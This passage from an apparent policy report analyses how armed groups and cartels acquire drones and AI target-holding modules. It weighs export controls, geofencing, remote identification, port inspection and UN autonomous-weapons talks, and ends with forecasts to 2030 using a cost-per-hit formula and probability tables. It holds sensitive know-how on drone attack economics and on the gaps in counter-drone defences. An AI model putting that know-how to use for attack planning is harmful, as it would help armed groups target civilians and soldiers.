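Some rules cover small modules based on who will use them and for what. American exporters need a licence for any item, however ordinary, if they know it will go into a drone with a range of 300 km or more in certain countries, including Yemen. They also need permission to sell to organisations on the American terrorism lists, such as the Houthis, JNIM and ISWAP. Several cartels, including CJNG and the Sinaloa Cartel, have been on these lists since February 2025. European Union law has a similar provision for unlisted goods meant for military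 use in countries under an arms embargo.

It is already illegal for an American company to sell CJNG a computer for its drones. But a cartel doesn't order under its own name, and an order for a few dozen modules looks like one for a university robotics course. In 2025, three years after Western governments had cut off such exports to Russia, Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding American-designed AI modules in Russian drones. Russia needs thousands of them and several dozen governments watch its trade, so a group that needs fifty would be much harder to notice.

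### Published AI models

Software that has been free to download for years is the hardest thing on the list to control. American export law mostly exempts published software. The Commerce Department tried once to control AI models directly, in January 2025, but its rule covered only unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It dropped the rule that May, along with the wider plan to control chip exports.

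Even that rule would not have covered vision models. A standard public set of training pictures has about 118,000 images. Running a model through all of them 300 times, at roughly 300 billion operations per image, takes about 10^19 operations, or one ten-millionth of the limit. One good gaming graphics card could finish the training in a couple of weeks, so chip controls don't help either.

Published models can't be recalled, and people have already copied the popular ones onto many computers. Joseph Redmon, who created one of the most widely used free programs for recognising objects, gave up computer vision research in 2020 because its military uses and threats to privacy troubled him, but other developers kept improving the program. Any new restriction would therefore affect only later models, and the existing ones are good enough for holding a target.

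Controls on data and testing are more promising than controls on published models. Free models were trained mostly on ordinary photographs taken at ground level. Labelled combat footage is scarce, expensive to make and held by fairly few armies and companies. Governments could require those companies to check their customers, as they do for other military goods, and armies could keep their labelled collections private. A collection posted online can't be recalled, any more than a published model can, so any restrictions have to be in place before it is released.

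Engineers' help is also scarce. One Ukrainian company's own staff took weeks to fit tracking software to a new drone. Export laws in the United States and Europe can cover technical assistance as well as goods, but enforcing them against a freelancer who answers questions online would be very difficult.

The chatbots that former Boko Haram members described are a somewhat different case, because a company runs them and can close a user's account, which is not possible with a published language model that runs offline.

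### Controls at the maker

Manufacturers can build geofencing into a drone, which is software that stops it from taking off or flying in places on a stored map, such as airports. DJI used geofencing for a decade and in 2017 appeared to block flights over much of Iraq and Syria, after the Islamic State had begun bombing with quadcopters. The group's drone campaign faded that year, but the group was also losing Mosul and the coalition was jamming its drones, so the effect of the geofence is unknown.

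In January 2025 DJI removed most of these blocks in the United States, as it had done in much of Europe the year before. Pilots now see a warning they can dismiss. The company said that this put responsibility back on the operator and that no regulator had required the blocks. It announced the change a few days after a hobby drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. The change probably matters for careless pilots. It makes no difference to a cartel bombing a village in Michoacán, because geofences protect places like airports and prisons, and the village had none.

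Remote identification is a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, and usually its pilot's position too. The United States began enforcing a requirement for it in March 2024, and the European Union has a similar one. A criminal can fly a drone that doesn't broadcast, but if every other drone near a stadium does, police can focus on the one that doesn't. This works only where police have receivers and most owners comply, which is largely true in Munich but not in northern Mali.

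The same signal can get pilots killed. In 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were using DJI's detection equipment to find Ukrainian drone pilots. If a resistance fighter in Sagaing flew a drone that broadcast its pilot's position, the junta could use the signal to target the fighter with artillery.

A bigger weakness of both measures is that no manufacturer can install limits on an FPV drone that someone assembles from parts. Built-in limits work only on the factory-made quadcopters that groups use for scouting and dropping bombs, and only if nobody has altered the software.

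Customer checks look more promising for farm drones than for consumer quadcopters. DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies went on buying its quadcopters through other countries. Farm drones cost thousands of dollars, need spare batteries and repairs, and usually come through a local dealer who knows the district. If a man with no farm bought ten, the dealer would probably suspect they weren't for farming. Manufacturers could, at little cost, try requiring dealers to report such orders and stop supplying those who don't.

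### What port inspection adds

Inspectors have to find a drone, though they don't need to know who made it or why somebody bought it. From 2016 a UN mission in Djibouti cleared commercial ships sailing to Houthi-held ports. Its mandate excluded vessels under 100 tons, including many of the dhows that smugglers use.

If inspectors seize a share *s* of the goods, the buyer has to order 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) items for each one that arrives. Century Foundation researchers guessed that authorities seize 10 to 20% of the arms bound for Yemen, which would raise the cost of each delivered item by 11 to 25%. Iran or the Houthis can easily afford that. The cost would double at a seizure rate of 50% and be five times as high at 80%, so seizures become a serious burden only at rates far higher than a poor country's customs service is likely to reach.

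Seizing rare items disrupts supply more. A ballistic missile motor might take months to replace, whereas a drone engine is one of thousands. Inspectors with limited time would do best to look for large, unusual objects, which also show up better on a scanner than a box of circuit boards. This approach helps much more against the Houthis' missiles than against FPV drones.

### Who pays for the controls

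Rules that make drones harder to get also affect civilians. Farmers in much of Asia spray crops with drones, hospitals in Rwanda receive blood by drone, and aid organisations use quadcopters to map floods and refugee camps.

A higher price may hurt farmers less than one might expect. Suppose a farm drone sprays 500 hectares a season and lasts three seasons. At $3,000 it costs $2 per hectare, and at $6,250, the price buyers in Myanmar ended up paying, it costs a little over $4. For a fighter who loses the drone after 20 flights, the same rise adds about $160 to the cost of each flight. The hectares and flights are illustrative, but the pattern should hold widely because fighters lose drones far more often than farmers do. A tax or licence fee would therefore fall mostly on fighters, though a poor farmer would still have to find the extra $3,250 up front.

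Bans and delays harm civilian users more than they harm smugglers, who don't apply for permits. A clinic that waits eight months for a customs permit has no drone in the meantime, even if it can afford one. A geofence over a whole war zone would also ground the drones that aid workers use to map it.

Higher prices also hurt poor groups much more than rich ones. Doubling the price of a $500 FPV that hits 15% of the time raises the cost of a hit from $3,300 to $6,700. CJNG, which makes its money from drugs, fuel theft and extortion, could easily absorb the increase, but a village militia in central Myanmar would have to halve its attacks. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the militia has the better cause, and export rules are not based on whose cause is better. They generally favour whoever holds the country's UN seat or the side the exporting country prefers, which in Myanmar's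 case was the junta.

A strict worldwide limit on FPV components would also hurt Ukraine, which depends on drones to defend its territory more than any other state does. Its manufacturers and volunteers rely heavily on Chinese parts.

Export controls achieve less when buyers have other suppliers. The Arab governments that couldn't buy American drones could turn to China. Cheap quadcopters have no comparable source outside China yet, so Chinese rules are unusually powerful for now. But tariffs and Chinese restrictions are pushing American, Ukrainian and other firms to build their own parts. As those industries grow, Beijing will lose some of its ability to cut off buyers, and no other government will gain it.

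Export controls seem worthwhile for long-range engines, missile parts and large drones, which few firms sell and few civilians need. For small drones, dealer checks and better customs data would help somewhat at low cost. The burden of trying to keep ordinary cameras, motors and small computers away from armed groups would probably outweigh the benefits.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike export controls, a treaty on autonomous weapons would limit what a weapon may do and would not restrict the trade in parts. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a set of possible elements for an agreement. The definition of an autonomous weapon in that text largely follows the group's earlier drafts.

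EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. A loose network of cameras, software and armed drones could therefore qualify, and its components could change from one strike to the next.

Just before the adoption, the chair of the group explained how to read another passage, according to a United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets, but a drone given only a category, such as tanks, still counts as autonomous. The chair also said that a system's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. By this reading, the definition would seem to exclude software that only holds a target the pilot has marked, which is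 the kind of AI that armed groups are most likely to have.

The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 never names armed groups, but it repeats that humanitarian law imposes obligations on "parties to armed conflict", a phrase that includes organised groups fighting a civil war. It would cover JNIM and the Houthis. Whether it covers a cartel is legally disputed, because the fighting has to be intense and the group organised enough to count as a party. Under the draft, states must also not transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, and must suppress violations on territory under their jurisdiction. A government that has lost control of a province can do little to suppress violations there.

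The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that others could use them for crime or terrorism. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The group had removed the second rule, which appeared in earlier drafts, but the ICRC still thought the remaining text good enough to start negotiations.

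Several governments had accepted the text because they didn't think it committed them to anything. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, stated that the text created no new legal duties and should not become the basis of a binding treaty. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how humans should control such weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and said another round of discussion would solve nothing (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

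Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations at the November conference, but the result was roughly another round of talks. The 128 countries in the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

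Mexico supports a ban, although its cartels are unlikely to obey one. A ban might still help Mexico by keeping factories from mass-producing drones that hunt people, because weapons that armies buy in bulk tend to leak out of depots and across borders. The closest precedent is the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines, which greatly reduced the open trade in factory-made mines, including among some countries that never signed. Yemen joined the treaty in 1998, but the Houthis now make landmines in their own workshops.

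## Forecasting the balance between armed groups and governments to 2030

Warnings about armed groups with drones and AI go back to at least 2017, long enough ago to check them against events. Forecasters were mostly right that attacks would spread and that defences would lag. They were less accurate about where the attacks would happen and how soon software would replace pilots.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

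The best-known forecast is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by 26 experts. They expected the misuse of drones to grow rapidly over the following decade, according to the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. They warned that their scenarios weren't definitive forecasts, so grading every one would be unfair, but they also made firmer claims.

Experts correctly predicted that drone use would grow. ACLED recorded 140 drone incidents in the world's conflicts in 2016 and more than 58,000 in 2025, according to the Century Foundation. But much of the increase comes from the war between the Russian and Ukrainian governments, not from the criminals and terrorists the experts worried about.

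The experts also expected a growing gap between attack and defence, because defences take a lot of capital while the means of attack were spreading widely. This came true in the Sahel. Milnes examined 245 drone incidents involving armed groups there and in neighbouring countries between September 2023 and July 2026. Defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten. In another 18 they fired at the drones with ordinary weapons, bringing down a drone in five of those 18. Drones reached their targets at all four of the best-equipped bases in the study, although the experts had expected heavily guarded sites to fare better.

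The experts' more dramatic ideas included one person launching many autonomous drones, and drones that recognise particular people's faces in a crowd. No one has documented an armed group doing either. Attackers have become hard to identify, as the experts predicted, but autonomy had little to do with it, because a pilot several kilometres away is already hard to find. Most of the attacks counted in Mexico were never attributed to any group.

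The most confident warnings concerned terrorism in the West, and so far they have been the least accurate. In September 2017 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators that he expected terrorists to bring drone attacks to the United States "imminently" (Security Affairs, *FBI Director*). A year later he predicted an attack on a vulnerable target such as a mass gathering (Security Today, *FBI Director*, 2018). Nine years after the first warning, there is no public record of such an attack. American agencies were still rehearsing for one in October 2025, in an exercise that simulated a swarm of explosive drones hitting people as they left a university hockey game (Unmanned Airspace, *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation*, 2025). However, *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) reports that lone attackers and small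 cells increasingly try to use commercial drones, whose small payloads limit the harm but not necessarily the fear.

In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that small numbers of home-made drones, piloted or autonomous, might raise the death toll of an atrocity from tens to hundreds. In December 2025 the RSF, an armed group in Sudan, killed more than a hundred people in a drone attack on Kalogi, although a foreign government had probably supplied the drones, rather than their being home-made. Russell was more worried about autonomous swarms that could kill tens of thousands of people and eventually millions. Nothing close to that has happened, but he gave no date for it.

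Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek assessed what terrorists could do with many drones at once in *A Plague of Locusts?* (2022), and argued in Small Wars Journal the same year that terrorists could easily buy numerous drones but would struggle to control them together. Their argument has held up well. In March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front sent about 25 drones in two waves against an army camp at Gao, in northern Mali. The attack took 18 pilots, according to Milnes, who estimates from Ukrainian training data that the preparation required some 8,600 hours of practice and 180 training drones. A Russian missile system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images from the next day showed no major damage.

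Others expected defences to cope with drones, largely because American jamming had countered most of the Islamic State's. For years this looked right. In March 2025 the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* still put the drone threat from extremist groups other than the Houthis close to its level of 2015 to 2017. It also argued that the war in Ukraine and advances in AI would end this stability. That was about half right, since cable-guided drones reached Mali within months, but nobody has shown that AI steered any of them. Rich defenders did learn to stop slow drones at a reasonable price, though only once Ukraine had large numbers of interceptor drones, some eight years after the battle of Mosul, and most poor governments still can't do so.

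Forecasters who were wrong mostly assumed that attackers would soon do whatever was technically possible. Armed groups instead chose what worked with the people and money they had, which meant piloted drones, some of them later controlled through a cable.

### A forecast from four inputs

For a single group, money and skill can go into a simple formula:

hits per year = money for drones ÷ cost per hit × (1 − share that defences stop)

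The diffusion lag sets the year the group gets AI guidance, which lowers its cost per hit. The price of defence determines how many sites the government can protect. An outside patron adds money or drones.

An illustrative group spends $100,000 a year on FPV drones. At the hit rates of ordinary pilots in Ukraine, each hit costs it about $3,300 without guidance and $930 with it. Suppose the group gets guidance at the start of 2029, four years after Ukraine adopted it on a large scale. The government has $20 million a year to protect 100 sites. Milnes prices an integrated defence at $2 million per site plus $400,000 a year, or about $800,000 a year over five years, so the budget covers 25 sites. If the equipment stops 80% of drones at those sites and attacks are spread evenly across all 100, it stops 20% of all drones.

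Before guidance arrives, this group hits about 24 targets a year. This pace is realistic because the Sahel incidents average about 20 a year for each of the four main groups.

| What changes | Hits, 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 220 |
| Guidance arrives at the start of 2027 | 340 |
| Guidance doesn't arrive by 2030 | 100 |
| Guidance works less well ($1,400 per hit) | 160 |
| Defences cost half as much and stop 40% | 170 |
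| A patron triples the group's supply | 660 |
| A patron triples it and guidance arrives in 2027 | 1,000 |

Whether an armed group has a patron makes the biggest difference. Milnes also thinks Sahelian groups lack drones more than skill, because they have neither an industry nor a state sponsor. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* adds that the drones a group gets seem to depend on outside support, technical know-how and the territory it holds, particularly transport routes.

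Cheaper defence helps less than the table suggests if the group can attack undefended sites instead. The lag before another group copies a method is also shorter within a region than between wars. Milnes finds that a second Sahelian group has sometimes copied a method in as little as two months, so the most important date is when the first group in a region gets the method.

The formula doesn't account for the difference between hitting targets and controlling territory. In April 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front and JNIM seized parts of Kidal, in northern Mali. It was a major operation, but the published footage shows only four drone strikes in the town. Ground forces did most of the fighting.

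### Four types of place

The Houthis are the clearest case of a group that governs and has a sponsor. Their supply could shrink if the blockade of Iran lasts, but it has recovered before. According to the Century Foundation, Iran's network found new routes after the fall of the Assad government in Syria cut one of its main ones. The Gulf states can afford interceptor drones and the crews to fly them. By 2030 the Houthis will therefore probably find it harder to hit well-guarded cities with slow drones, but about as easy as it is now to threaten merchant ships. Their hold on the capital depends more on infantry, and on whether their opponents' foreign partners stay, than on drones.

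In a rich criminal market such as Mexico, money hardly limits the number of drones, so a patron would add little and the lag matters most. GNET argues, fairly, that criminal groups will adopt drones and that only the speed is uncertain. They will probably adopt on-board guidance first where they have started losing drones to jamming. Cheaper defences would reach the villages last.

Myanmar is an example of an insurgency against a well-armed regime. If guidance cuts the cost per hit by the same factor for both sides, the ratio of their hits doesn't change, and the side with more drones stays ahead. If the regime adopted guidance later than its opponents, they would gain a temporary advantage like the one they had in 2023. But the regime has more money and access to Chinese factories, so a change in Chinese policy would probably matter more than any improvement in software.

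For a poor state that starts with almost no air defence, the price of defences matters most. In a simulation by Milnes, integrated defences cut expected losses by 48 to 89%, depending on the type of site. Smoke grenades, which cost as little as $25 each, cut expected casualties by 17 to 25% even at sites with no other equipment. Soldiers could also fly their own quadcopters as lookouts. JNIM's published lists of captured equipment typically include at most one government drone per raid.

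Many governments are buying large drones, which can find and bomb a convoy but don't protect an outpost from an FPV drone. Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren’t the Solution to Africa’s Security Crises* reports that African purchases of drones, mostly large ones, have risen every year since 2015.

### Predictions to 2030

The probabilities in the table are the author's estimates. They draw on the four inputs and the record of past forecasts, but are not calculated with the formula. The deadline is the end of 2030 unless the table gives another date.

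| Prediction | Probability | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigators document working terminal guidance in a drone recovered from a Mexican cartel or a Sahelian armed group | 30% by end of 2028, 60% by end of 2030 | Police seize guidance modules in a workshop; investigators get access to more wreckage | Groups keep choosing cable; governments keep wreckage to themselves |
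| Officials or named investigators confirm a fibre-optic drone attack in Mexico by the end of 2027 | 80% | More seizures of fibre; better jamming | High cable prices; arrests of trained pilots |
| Investigators show that software coordinated ten or more drones in an armed group's attack, without a pilot for each | 15% | A state sponsor passes on such software; it becomes routine in Ukraine | Armies themselves still use it rarely in 2028 |
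| A terrorist drone attack kills someone at a public gathering in the United States | 25% | A fatal attack in Europe; foiled plots with working devices | Several years with fewer attempts |
| The Houthis hold Sana'a on 31 December 2030 | 75% | A Saudi deal that pays public salaries | Emirati forces return; the Houthi leadership splits |
| ACLED records more drone strikes by Myanmar's military than by its opponents in each year from 2027 to 2029 | 70% | China keeps its export limits | China falls out with the junta |
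| A government in Mali, Burkina Faso or Niger reports 50 drones destroyed by interceptor drones | 35% | A foreign partner supplies interceptors and trainers | Budgets keep going to large drones |
| An armed group holds Bamako, Ouagadougou or Niamey for at least 30 days | 20% | A new fuel blockade; an army mutiny | A ceasefire; a split between armed groups |

The first estimate rests on two guesses. There is perhaps an 85% chance that at least one of these groups will be using terminal guidance regularly by the start of 2028. If so, investigators might have a 30% chance each year of recovering a working example and publishing the proof. That gives them a 66% chance over three years, or 56% after allowing for the chance that no group is using it regularly. The small chance of a find in 2027 raises the estimate to about 60%. It would be about 80% if investigators were twice as likely to find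 proof and about 40% if they were half as likely, so the outcome depends almost as much on the investigators as on the groups.

For the attack in the United States, a simple starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely an event is when the record is short. Under this rule, after *n* years without an event, the chance of another *m* years without one is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Nine years without an attack give a 71% chance of four more, and so a 29% chance of an attack in that time. More frequent attempts are a reason to go higher, but the prediction covers only fatal attacks on gatherings, which is a reason to go lower, so 25% seems about right.

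The estimate for the three Sahelian capitals depends little on drones, which JNIM hardly used when it cut off Bamako's fuel. If armed groups in the region had no drones, a reasonable estimate would still be around 17%.

Demobilisation in Ukraine could shift several of these numbers. sUAS News' *When the Guns Fall Silent, The Drones Won't* (2026) reports that the country's defence ministry plans to start a phased demobilisation by the end of 2026, beginning with the soldiers who have served longest. Many of them are experienced drone pilots. If police in Mexico or Colombia begin arresting former Ukrainian instructors, the first two predictions should go up.

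### Other forecasts

Few experts attach dates or probabilities to their forecasts. One exception is a small play-money market, Manifold's *Will a fully autonomous military drone cost less than $1000 by 2028?*, which gave a 66% chance in December 2025. The drone would have to find its own target at a range of at least 20 km, but it would need to hit only a little more than 10% of the time, a rate ordinary FPV pilots already achieve. The criteria also don't specify who must own the drone, so the chance that an armed group will use many such drones together could be much lower than 66%.

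Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, doesn't expect AI to transform terrorism overnight, and thinks it will mainly make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier. That fits what former Boko Haram members say about chatbots. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, is more pessimistic about Africa, where he thinks easier access to drones has already given armed groups an advantage. Both views could be right, since the advantage in Africa has come from piloted drones.

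Military Africa, a news outlet quoted by ADF Magazine, reports that drone incidents involving armed groups in Africa are doubling or tripling every year. Starting from roughly 90 a year, the average in the Sahel data, four years of doubling would produce about 1,400 incidents in 2030, and four years of tripling about 7,300. The groups could conceivably reach the lower figure with a sponsor's help, but the higher one would require an industry that none of them has.

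Milnes, the most detailed forecast for comparison, projects that losses at a site with unchanged equipment will roughly double within twelve months, as attacks become more frequent and pilots more skilled. It also projects that advanced pilots will fly 25% of attacks, up from 16% in 2025. The formula gives a slower rise for a group without guidance or a patron, because it assumes a constant budget. Incident data should show by mid-2027 which forecast is closer.
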